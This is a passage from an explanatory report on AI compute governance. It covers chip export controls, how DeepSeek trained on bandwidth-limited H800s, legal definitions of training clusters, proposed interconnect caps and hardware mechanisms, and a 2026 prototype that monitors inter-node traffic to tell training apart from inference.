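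Critics also worried about how much trade the wider rule would stop. Under the earlier bandwidth limit, NVIDIA could still sell a valuable product. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that overly broad controls imposed by the United States alone could harm American chip companies and send customers elsewhere.

### DeepSeek's experience with slower links

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented large model trained on H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for 54 days in the main phase of training, or about 2.66 million chip-hours. The company described how it worked with the hardware in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and in a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

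An H800 can send 200 GB/s to other chips in its server, compared with 450 GB/s for an H100. DeepSeek achieved about 160 GB/s with its H800s. Its servers were connected by the same 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards as those in an H100 cluster, which carry 50 GB/s per chip. The export rule had therefore led NVIDIA to slow the scale-up network within servers but not the scale-out network between them.

According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism because the H800's NVLink bandwidth was limited. DeepSeek instead chose a layout that sent much of the traffic between servers.

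DeepSeek designed the model to reduce that traffic. Each token in DeepSeek-V3 uses eight specialised experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. Without a limit, a token's data might have to travel to eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted the choice of experts to at most four servers per token. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it to the chips there that hold the chosen experts.

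DeepSeek also sent the data to the experts as 8-bit numbers. The model represents each token with 7,168 numbers, so sending it to four servers takes about 29 KB per layer. Sending it to eight servers as 16-bit numbers would take 115 KB, four times as much. The experts' results return at higher precision, so the saving on the full round trip is smaller.

These choices left NVLink with spare capacity. Because NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, each server could pass an incoming token to an average of 3.2 experts without delaying the next one. Across four servers, each token could reach about 13 experts, and the model used eight. In this layout, the tighter constraint was the links between servers, which the export rule had not slowed.

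Communication still took up computing resources. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek assigned 20 of them, or 15%, to moving data. Using those 20 for calculation instead would have given the chip 18% more units for training. The gain from switching to H100s would have been smaller, since an H100 cluster must also move data between servers. DeepSeek asked hardware makers to build separate processors for moving data.

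*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the chips' average useful speed at about 39% of their theoretical 16-bit maximum. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. By this measure, the slower links do not seem to have slowed training much. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast, so its percentage should have been higher, all else being equal. The two models also have very different designs.

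The case shows that a skilled company could train a strong model even with scale-up bandwidth cut by more than half. Nobody trained the same model on H100s, so it is unclear how much the slower links added to training time and expense. The work also required unusually capable engineers, and companies that tried similar adaptations and failed would have had little reason to publish their results.

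DeepSeek-V3 provides even less evidence about whether a strict limit between pods would work, because the H800 limit that failed was much milder. Each H800 could send 200 GB/s within a server and 50 GB/s outside it. The bureau's 2023 request for technical solutions gave 1 GB/s as an example limit for an entire group of up to 256 accelerators. At that speed, DeepSeek could not have exchanged expert data between servers in the same way.

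### Bandwidth in the rules of 2025 and 2026

After the US government dropped the bandwidth test, NVIDIA no longer had to slow the links on chips for China. Its next such chip, the H20, had the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100 and faster memory, but less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. The H20's score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 threshold and its density of 2.9 was under the 3.2 limit, so NVIDIA could sell it without a licence or even a notification.

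The H20 was well suited to inference because how fast a model generates an answer often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Its fast links also allowed many chips to serve one large model. A rule based only on computing performance did not account for these strengths.

In April 2025, the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20. NVIDIA disclosed in an investor filing that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to the filing, officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

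In 2022, slow links could exempt a powerful chip from US controls. When link speed returned to US policy in 2025, fast links could instead bring a much less powerful chip under control. The new requirement covered chips with either fast memory or fast links, so the H20's fast memory would have kept it under control even with slower links.

The government imposed this requirement by notifying NVIDIA directly. The 2022 rule had created a similar procedure for supercomputers, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security can tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence. Direct notice is quick, but NVIDIA's filing gave no numerical thresholds that other companies or researchers could examine. Within months, the government changed course again and agreed to license H20 sales.

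The H200 policy was a larger change. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that on 13 January 2026 the bureau began considering applications to sell this chip and comparable ones to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The published limits cover total processing performance (below 21,000) and memory bandwidth (below 6,500 GB/s), but not link speed. The H200 has the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100.

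The conditions cap shipments to China at half of the equivalent shipments to US customers and require the chips to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States first. Sellers must identify the users, including remote users. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under one million H200s on these terms. They doubt that the United States can reliably check what happens to the chips after they arrive.

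Tang and Tran count cluster-scale networking among the H200's advantages over Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The 2022 rule tried to deny Chinese buyers this advantage. By February 2026, the published rules for selling chips to China no longer restricted networking separately, and a licensed buyer could have both H100-class computing power and full-speed links.

Link-speed limits on chip exports also don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country over the internet, because nobody exports a chip to the company. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control authority to this kind of access, but the bill was still before Congress when Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026.

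### Legal definitions of a cluster

Export rules mostly classify individual chips, but a law on reporting or inspection has to define what makes a set of chips a group.

The 2022 export rule did this for supercomputers without using link speed. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

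The volume limit stands in for a test of how closely the chips are connected. When asked whether the type of interconnect mattered, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores in one place, joined by a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. It added that it did not mean computers connected over long distances through the internet. Low-communication training across distant sites would therefore fall outside the definition.

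Commenters pointed out that an owner could start below the threshold and later add equipment from another supplier. The first supplier would have no easy way to know. The bureau answered that exporters should act on information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect them to collect statements from every computer user in China. It also asked the public whether more ordinary commercial data centres would count as supercomputers as chips improved.

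Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, included link speed explicitly. Companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that met three conditions:

- its machines were together in a single data centre;
- they were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s;
- its theoretical maximum capacity for AI training was 10²⁰ operations per second.

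"Transitively connected" means that two machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link. If machine A connects to B, and B connects to C, all three count as part of the same cluster. Without the word "transitively", almost no large cluster would have qualified, since its machines communicate through switches.

The number of H100s depends on how one counts operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is roughly 101,000 chips:

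**10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000**

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit operations, so only about 50,500 are needed to reach the threshold. That falls to about 25,000 with NVIDIA's figures for "sparsity", a technique that doubles the theoretical speed by skipping zeros. The order did not specify which figure to use. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller groups. By NVIDIA's 8-bit figure, 80 of its Rubin racks, each with 72 accelerators, would be enough.

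The order also required reports from developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster that only just met the cluster test could complete such a run in 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed. The test could therefore identify sites capable of a run this large before anyone started one.

Whether a system met the speed condition could depend on which part of the network was measured. A DGX H100 has eight 400 Gbit/s network cards, so it exceeds 100 Gbit/s whether one measures a single card or the whole server. In a multiplane network, however, one 800 Gbit/s card could split its capacity into eight connections of 100 Gbit/s each. None of these connections would be "over" 100 Gbit/s, although the card as a whole would be.

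A cluster below the speed threshold could also still be useful for training. In the earlier example, each replica of a 671-billion-parameter model is spread over 16 servers. A server with a total of 100 Gb/s would take about 13 seconds to send its share of the gradients. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that a training step for DeepSeek-V3 took about 20 seconds, so the exchange could fit within the step if most of it happened during calculation. Such slow links would seriously hinder expert parallelism between servers, but a developer could choose a layout that avoids it.

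Under the order, these conditions were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that kept the 10²⁰ threshold, ruled out counting sparsity and raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The proposal dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s at each of two sites and joins the sites with several 400 Gb/s fibre links. Neither site alone reaches 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. The executive order would have excluded both sites, while the proposed rule could have treated them as one cluster of 120,000 chips. If the company instead used low-communication training over a 5 Gb/s link, neither definition would have combined the sites.

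The higher networking threshold, 300 Gbit/s, could also exclude some hardware. The 64-chip version of Amazon's Trainium2 gives each chip 200 Gbit/s to the scale-out network. The link from each chip is therefore below the threshold, but the combined links from each server are well above it. A speed threshold has to specify whether it applies to each chip or each server.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule. By then, no court or regulator had worked through these cases.

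### A much lower threshold

MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a far stricter definition in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, or 16 "H100-equivalents".

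Two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, and adding a third would exceed it. Counted in 16-bit operations, this limit is more than 6,000 times lower than the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers is over 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to work together. An owner could not avoid this definition by slowing the cables inside a building, because the chips would still be in the same place. Training across several sites at 5 Gbit/s would not legally avoid it either, because the chips would be working together.

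The draft sets a low threshold because it would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require oversight of those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days, but would need five years for 10²⁴. Inspectors would therefore have years to discover a single group below the threshold before it could complete a prohibited run.

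Several groups could do so much faster. Five of them, with 80 H100s in total, would reach 10²⁴ operations in a year if they cooperated perfectly. Under the draft, they would count as one illegal cluster. To enforce this, an inspector would first have to discover that they were cooperating, which would be difficult because low-communication training would produce only modest traffic between them.

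Tang and Tran describe the same problem for cloud computing. Experts in their working group estimated that if a customer could split a job among about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the job's full size. This would lower the threshold in Executive Order 14110 from about 100,000 H100s to 10,000.

A lower threshold affects more people who have done nothing wrong. To find connected jobs, cloud providers might have to compare payments, access times and usage patterns across accounts, including those of universities and small companies. Some members of the working group replied that a well-chosen threshold could still exclude most ordinary users, because frontier training needs far more computing power than they do. This argument is much weaker for a threshold of 16 H100s, which many university laboratories and start-ups exceed.

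The table compares the definitions. The numbers of H100s are approximate.

| Definition | Computing threshold | What makes the chips a group | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer in the 2022 export rule | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 petaflops (32-bit) | Being within 41,600 cubic feet | 1,500 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | One data centre and links over 100 Gbit/s | 50,500 to 101,000, without sparsity |
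| Proposed reporting rule of 2024 | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity | Links over 300 Gbit/s | 50,500 to 101,000 |
| MIRI draft | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Same place, over 25 Gbit/s between servers, or working together | 17 |

### Laws that count training instead

The European Union and California avoid having to define a cluster by basing their thresholds on the computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

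Neither law's threshold depends on where the chips are or how fast they communicate. A developer that moves training from one large cluster to ten small ones still has to count all the operations. Low-communication training therefore does not avoid the threshold, and may push a developer over it if the method wastes computation.

The weakness of a threshold on training compute is that the regulator depends mainly on the developer's own count, which is complete only once training is finished. A cluster's owner can report the cluster before training begins, and that report would also cover hardware the owner uses for inference, which a training total leaves out.

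The thresholds work differently when applied to known training runs. The next table applies only the numerical tests, ignoring which country each developer is in and whether the law was in force at the time.

| Training run | Cluster test of Executive Order 14110 | MIRI draft's cluster test | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Below | Above | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Below | Above | Below | Below |
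| Llama 3.1 405B | Below | Above | Above | Below |

Counted in 16-bit operations, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 2% of the executive order's threshold capacity, and training the model took about a third of the computation in the EU threshold. A single Covenant-72B site would have exceeded MIRI's limit, because a participant's eight B200 accelerators have the capacity of about 18 H100s.

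## Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

The thresholds in these laws only classify hardware, whereas an interconnect limit would change it by capping the bandwidth between pods (groups of chips). Each pod could still run a model for users, but pods that tried to train one large model together would spend most of their time waiting for data.

### A request from the Commerce Department

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for hardware designs that might earn an exemption from the export rules, and gave an example that used a bandwidth limit. A manufacturer would sell up to 256 accelerators as a single product, together with their processors and network cards. The links inside the product would be fast, but its communication with anything outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic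 signature and keep the private key in a tamper-proof component. The bureau wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, time to market, and customer demand.

A cap in one direction could be enough, because a replica in training has to both send its own gradients and receive the others'. If the cap applied only to outgoing data, the owner could still load a new model quickly. A single 400 Gb/s network card would receive 1.34 TB of weights in about 27 seconds.

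The research institute RAND published a working paper on the subject in January 2024, a month after the deadline for comments. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* lists Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues as authors and gives a subtitle that closely follows the wording of the bureau's question. The paper introduced the "fixed set", a hardware design in which a chip can communicate quickly only with a predefined group of other chips.

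### Fixed sets

With a fixed set, the manufacturer decides before the sale which chips belong together. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and authorise each to connect only to the others. A hardware root of trust, the protected component on which a device's other security checks depend, would guard these connections. The chips would also test themselves and stop working if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod.

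The chips would therefore do the routine checking, and a government would deal mainly with the manufacturer. The government would have to trust that the manufacturer had set up the pods honestly and that owners could not extract the keys or modify the chips over years of owning them. O'Gara and colleagues say it is an open question how someone outside the data centre could confirm that a pod was still intact.

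Repairs are a problem for this design because a replacement chip would not be on the pod's list. If the manufacturer can add chips to the list, so can an attacker who obtains its signing key, but if nobody can add them, the pod shrinks with each failure. The manufacturer could include spare chips from the start, but the owner would then pay for idle hardware or, if the spares could run alongside the other chips, have a larger pod than the rule was meant to allow.

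### Adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible design that lets a regulator change the limit after the chips are sold. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and verifies any other chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Each chip also stores a cap on how many others it may communicate with, and only an authorised party can raise it. The chip checks the cap periodically and reduces or stops its communication if the regulator has lowered it.

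Capping how many partners each chip can have would not by itself limit the size of a cluster. In a ring all-reduce, for example, thousands of chips could synchronise even if each had very few partners. The cap would have to limit the total number of chips in a connected group, including those connected only through other chips.

No single device can easily detect that whole group. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's processor can detect only its own connections, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. The operator's management software has information about the whole group, but the operator might be able to alter the software.

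Their proposed solution is for the chips to encrypt all the data they send to each other. It could work as follows:

1. Each accelerator encrypts everything that leaves it.
2. A regulator, or another party that both sides trust, gives the keys to a particular group of chips, up to the permitted number.
3. Chips in the group can read each other's data. Any other chip receives only unreadable data.
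4. To change the limit, the regulator issues keys for a larger or smaller group.

The list of chips that hold keys would also record how the operator had configured the cluster. An auditor could use the list, along with signed statements from the chips, to confirm that a declared training run included every chip able to take part.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. The H100 has dedicated circuits for encrypting traffic over PCIe but not over NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues expected later chips to add circuits for NVLink to protect customers' models, and NVIDIA's Rubin rack does encrypt NVLink traffic. Using that feature for oversight would still require someone other than the owner to control the keys. For chips without these circuits, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that devices could challenge each other at random intervals to prove their identity, though they expect this to be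 less secure.

Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would place a separate processor next to the AI chip to enforce many kinds of rules, including limits on links. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say this "guarantee processor" could be used to make verifiable claims about what a chip has done and will do. They wrote the report for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, and think the design would be most useful for international agreements.

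The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, sets two requirements. The first is that nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. The second is that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware, so the processor must be able to run general-purpose programs.

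As Scher and Thiergart describe it, such a processor could control which other chips its own chip communicates with, or save snapshots of the chip's memory for later checks. An enclosure around the processor and the chip would destroy the chip if it detected an intrusion.

An adjustable cap is more useful than a fixed set because the right limit depends on training methods, which keep improving. But being able to change the cap also gives attackers another target. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone might send the chips a false instruction to raise the cap, and they don't know whether regulators can change limits remotely without creating a weakness that a moderately well-funded attacker could use. A country that bought the chips would also have to trust whoever could authorise changes. Two countries could require both to sign each change, but either could then block a change that the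 other considered urgent.

### Limits added to existing networks

Scher and Thiergart propose a limit that needs no new chips. The operator would install special network equipment around each pod, with a physical switch that sets the pod's connection to the outside to either an ordinary speed, such as 400 Gb/s, or only 1 Mb/s. The links inside the pod would stay fast in either position.

Inspectors would check the equipment on random visits and watch the switches through security cameras. They would also monitor the supply of approved cables, in case someone secretly made a batch with more capacity. They would not need access to the operator's algorithms, model weights or data.

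This arrangement requires less trust in the chips' manufacturer than the other designs do, but more trust in the inspection. The inspectors have to find every cable that leaves a pod and make sure the cameras have no blind spots. They also have to consider hidden radio transmitters. Scher and Thiergart note that researchers have trained a one-billion-parameter model across separate machines at 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

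They rate the feasibility as high and estimate that the work would take less than two years. If large training runs became safe, or a treaty ended, the operator could easily restore the fast links without buying new chips. But a government that decided to break the agreement could also restore them, and start training soon after expelling the inspectors.

### How low the cap has to be

The proposed caps differ by a factor of 8,000, and a cap's size determines whether it would still work against low-communication training. The table shows how many times longer it would take to train the 671-billion-parameter model under three of the caps, assuming one replica per pod, ten-second steps and exchanges that overlap with calculation.

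| Training method | Data each replica sends | 1 GB/s cap (the bureau's example) | 1 MB/s cap | 1 Mb/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 270 GB/s | 270 times | 270,000 times | 2.1 million times |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 100 steps | 2.7 GB/s | 2.7 times | 2,700 times | 21,000 times |
| Streaming DiLoCo, with 400 times less traffic | 0.67 GB/s | No slowdown | 670 times | 5,400 times |
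| Covenant-72B's method, uploads only | 0.06 GB/s | No slowdown | 61 times | 490 times |

The bureau's example would have stopped the usual training methods of 2023, but Streaming DiLoCo would fit under it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this criticism of fixed sets in general, arguing that training with a hundredth of the usual communication undermines their central premise and that they may offer only modest benefits in the near term. The objection is strong against a cap of 1 GB/s, but under a cap of 1 Mb/s, training that communicates a hundred times less would still take about 21,000 times longer.

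Scher and Thiergart chose 1 Mb/s with such methods in mind. They started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose gradients take up 812 GB per exchange. They assumed that developers could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the average bandwidth needed to 13.1 MB/s. To make even this training take 100 times longer, the cap has to be about 131 KB/s, or roughly 1 Mb/s.

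In 2024 this 10,000-fold reduction was a guess, made by multiplying results from separate experiments. Covenant-72B has since reduced uploads about 4,400-fold, though its downloads were much larger. A server could reduce the downloads by merging the updates first, at least if it could compress the result again without damaging the model.

Scher and Thiergart also considered a developer who claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is actually training one enormous model with its layers spread across them. If each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, a cap of 125 KB/s would let only 12.5 tokens per second pass from one pod to the next. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second, and training on a trillion tokens would still take 25 years. By comparison, Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 2.6 million tokens per second.

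Whether a 100-fold slowdown is enough depends on how many chips the developer has. With 128,000 H100s in 1,000 pods, the developer could still train as fast as someone with 1,280 unrestricted H100s. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, those 1,280 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This assumes that 1,000 replicas could train one model efficiently, but the controlled comparisons of DiLoCo stop at eight replicas. The quality lost by adding replicas would add to the effect of the cap.

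Milder caps might achieve very little. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) models how running times depend on the network for several workloads, including xAI's Grok-1 model and inference with a small Llama model. Running times stayed nearly the same over large ranges of bandwidth and delay, and bandwidth began to matter only once the chips had to wait for data. A regulator who halved or quartered the speed of a network with bandwidth to spare might therefore burden the owner without noticeably slowing training.

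### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a simple limit could separate training from inference on real hardware. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, supervised the project. The pair rented two nodes from Microsoft Azure, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The chips within a node communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s, much slower than NVLink.

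A small monitoring program on each node recorded how many bytes and packets passed between the nodes and sent the totals to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic crossed a threshold. Under the protocol, the verifier would supply the program and choose the threshold. The prover would install the program and declare that it covered every link and that nobody had altered the results. In the weakest version the verifier trusts this declaration, while in a stronger one the hardware signs it.

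The training workloads adjusted two existing models, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The inference workloads were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model run on a single node, an image generator and a video generator.

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Close to zero, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
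| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation, one image every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer pauses |

Ordinary training used more than 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference, close to what the theoretical calculations predict. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed an alarm threshold of 1 MB/s, which all the inference workloads stayed below after the model had loaded. They added a second alarm for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour.

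The DiLoCo test was an attempt to evade detection. It reduced the data sent from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the spikes in traffic were still far above the threshold and set off the alarm.

DiLoCo training is easier to detect than to prevent. If the nodes had been limited to 1 MB/s in total, transferring 10 TB would have taken about 116 days, and 100 GB about 28 hours. That cap would have made ordinary training impractically slow, but a patient developer could still have finished the DiLoCo run.

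The test also left out compression. With Covenant-72B's method, one update of an eight-billion-parameter model is about 220 MB. Several would fit into the hourly allowance of 2 GB, and the cap of 1 MB/s would delay each by less than four minutes. An update of the 671-billion-parameter model would be about 18 GB and would take five hours to send at that speed. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether a cap could stop someone from training a small model with the best available methods.

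Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the other weaknesses. They call their program trivially easy to deceive because it runs on the prover's own machines. It took a reading every 15 seconds, so a short burst between readings could escape the first alarm, leaving only the hourly alarm to catch it. Sending two gigabytes over a 100 Gb/s link takes only 0.16 seconds. A hard cap would not have this weakness, because it limits traffic whether or not anyone is measuring it.

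The pair used only four chips and small models, which also avoided most of the complications of a real data centre. Besides reinforcement learning, they left out the small experiments that occupy many of a developer's chips, and scientific work such as weather simulation. Their program monitored only the main network link and PCIe, and a complete version would have to cover the management network and every other card. The experiment shows that the basic measurement is easy, and the pair estimate that an engineering team could set it up in a couple of person-weeks. They recommend repeating the experiment on newer hardware, with people who seriously try to defeat the monitoring.

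Amodo built a hardware version at about the same time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it used data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors, to limit a server tray's bandwidth. A DPU runs its software separately from the server, so a verifier could in principle control the DPU while the operator controlled everything else. That would address the prototype's most serious weakness, provided the operator could not remove the card or send data around it. In a rack such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a cap on the network cards would leave the NVLink connections between trays at full speed, so the pod would be the whole rack.

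### How large a pod should be

A pod has to be large enough to serve users efficiently but too small to train a dangerous model by itself. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the best models fitted into the memory of roughly ten chips but ran much more efficiently on pods of around 128. DeepSeek uses slightly larger groups of 144 chips to write answers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could hold eight copies of a trillion-parameter model for interactive use. These estimates suggest that a pod of one or two modern racks would be enough for many current models.

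Such a pod can also do a great deal of training. The table shows how long one pod would need to perform as many operations as each of two well-known training runs, if its chips worked at 40% of their maximum speed. The figures are based on 16-bit operations for the H100 and 8-bit operations for Rubin.

| Pod | Operations used for DeepSeek-V3 | Operations estimated for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 2 years | 13 years |
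| 256 H100s | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 72 Rubin accelerators (one rack) | 11 weeks | 16 months |
| 256 Rubin accelerators | 3 weeks | 4.5 months |

In 2023, a company could train a model of moderate size within one set of 256 accelerators, the size the bureau used as an example. A set of 256 Rubin accelerators could match the computation estimated for training GPT-4 in under five months, without communicating with other sets. Better algorithms would reduce the time further.

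A limit on a pod's computing power would last longer than a limit on its number of chips, but it would soon conflict with how manufacturers build their products. One Rubin rack can perform about as many 8-bit operations per second as 640 H100s. A regulator who wanted smaller pods would have to divide the rack's NVLink network, which would make inference with the largest models less efficient. NVIDIA also plans scale-up groups of 1,152 chips. If companies come to rely on groups of that size to serve their best models, there may be no pod size that allows this use and still prevents large training runs.

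Small pods could also restrict inference. Scher and Thiergart note that Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit into the memory of eight H100s when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. An operator with isolated pods of four chips could therefore show that it was not running very large models efficiently. This would suit a treaty that restricted the use of certain models as well as their training, though developers can compress a finished model to fit into less memory.

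### Costs for ordinary users

A cap low enough to stop compressed training is close to the bandwidth that ordinary inference uses. Scher and Thiergart calculated 85 KB/s of inference traffic for their pod, which is under their cap of 125 KB/s. But the 72-chip pod uses 1.44 MB/s, which is more than 11 times that cap and above the prototype's 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart expect that text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would reduce the 72-chip pod's traffic to about 90 KB/s. The operator would then have to run the compression at both ends, and traffic would have little room to grow.

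Images take up far more space than text. In the prototype, generating one image every two seconds produced traffic peaks of 700 KB/s. If that took two chips, a pod of 72 generating images at the same rate per chip would reach about 25 MB/s. Stronger image compression would lower that figure, but the prototype's threshold can't apply unchanged to a larger pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest that some pods might have to produce only text, while others work under closer supervision. They accept that a treaty might have to block image generation elsewhere.

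Since loading a large model through a 1 Mb/s link would take months, Scher and Thiergart would let a pod use its fast connection occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. A developer could try to exchange gradients during these openings. At Llama 3.1 405B's 6.2 seconds per training step, each pod would take about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with a few hundred in published DiLoCo experiments. That is probably far too many for ordinary training.

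The openings would be more useful for reinforcement learning, because the pods that write answers could receive updated weights every two days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending all weights through a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that a model was permitted before forwarding its weights. This could block updates to unpermitted models, but the verifier would then have to handle the weights, which are the operator's most valuable secret.

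A university or company that trains a medium-sized model on 1,000 chips could not do so at all with isolated pods of 128. The owner of a fixed set could not fix this, whereas a regulator could raise an adjustable cap or approve faster network equipment for a particular project. O'Gara and colleagues also ask how a limit in shared network equipment would affect other kinds of computing. Scientific simulations, for instance, may need fast links between many nodes.

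Buyers of fixed sets might save some money in return. According to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, the network accounts for roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models. Customers who wanted chips only for inference could do without much of the equipment that connects pods. They might voluntarily choose a cheaper capped product, especially if it were exempt from export controls.

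### Tampering

A cap on links may be easier to defeat than limits on individual chips. Someone who wants to use 12,800 individually licensed chips illegally has to defeat the control on each one. O'Gara and colleagues explain that if the same chips sit in 100 pods with capped links, a few compromised devices may be enough. The chips in each pod can add up their gradients internally, and a single device can pass the total to the other pods. By the earlier figures, Streaming DiLoCo would need only 0.67 GB/s from each pod, which one ordinary 10 Gb/s connection could carry.

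Data could also bypass a control on NVLink by travelling over PCIe to the server's main processor, which could forward it over another network. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to reduce performance and suggest that manufacturers could slow it further by adding delay to PCIe. But added delay would not prevent training with DiLoCo, which exchanges data only rarely. A cap would have to cover total traffic across all routes, as the 2022 export rule did when it added up a chip's connections.

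How much protection is needed depends on who might cheat. A software monitor may be enough for a company that wants to demonstrate its good behaviour and would lose customers if it were caught lying. Scher and Thiergart assume that an agreement between rival states would face attackers with the resources of a government. They worry particularly about the private key inside each chip, because someone who extracted it could make another device imitate the chip.

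Physical inspection and protected hardware can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An inspector might find an extra cable that the chips can't detect, while signed statements from the chips could reveal a change the owner made between inspections. Using both would cost more and give the verifier more access to the site, which some operators would resist.

### Chips already in use

Fixed sets and most adjustable caps would apply only to new chips, leaving millions of existing accelerators unrestricted for years. Updates might add some controls to existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a firmware update that disables a chip unless it has a current licence from a regulator. It estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year. The update would control whether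 a chip works at all, not which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Owners would have to hand over their hardware for this, and someone would have to confirm that they had not held any back.

Capping bandwidth in network equipment is the most direct way to limit older chips, because the cap doesn't depend on what is inside them. But it works only in data centres that the verifier knows about and can enter. An owner with undeclared chips could connect them at full speed somewhere else, so the cap would need a reliable inventory of accelerators.

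Governments could also use export rules to encourage manufacturers to add controls to the next generation of chips. The bureau's 2023 request offered an exemption as a reward. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, instead proposes keeping the current controls and extending them to more chips that lack approved security features. It lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features that could qualify, alongside location checks and licensing. A manufacturer that left out approved features would lose foreign sales, which would give it a commercial reason to develop them before any treaty required them.

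## Checking what chips do from their network traffic

A bandwidth cap restricts even cluster users who follow the rules. Monitoring leaves the links at full speed while a verifier checks how the operator uses them. The verifier can infer what kind of work is under way from metadata, such as how much data crosses a link, when it crosses, and how much power the chips draw. Alternatively, the verifier can copy the data itself with a network tap and repeat some of the calculations to check whether the operator described them truthfully.

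### Classifying work from measurements

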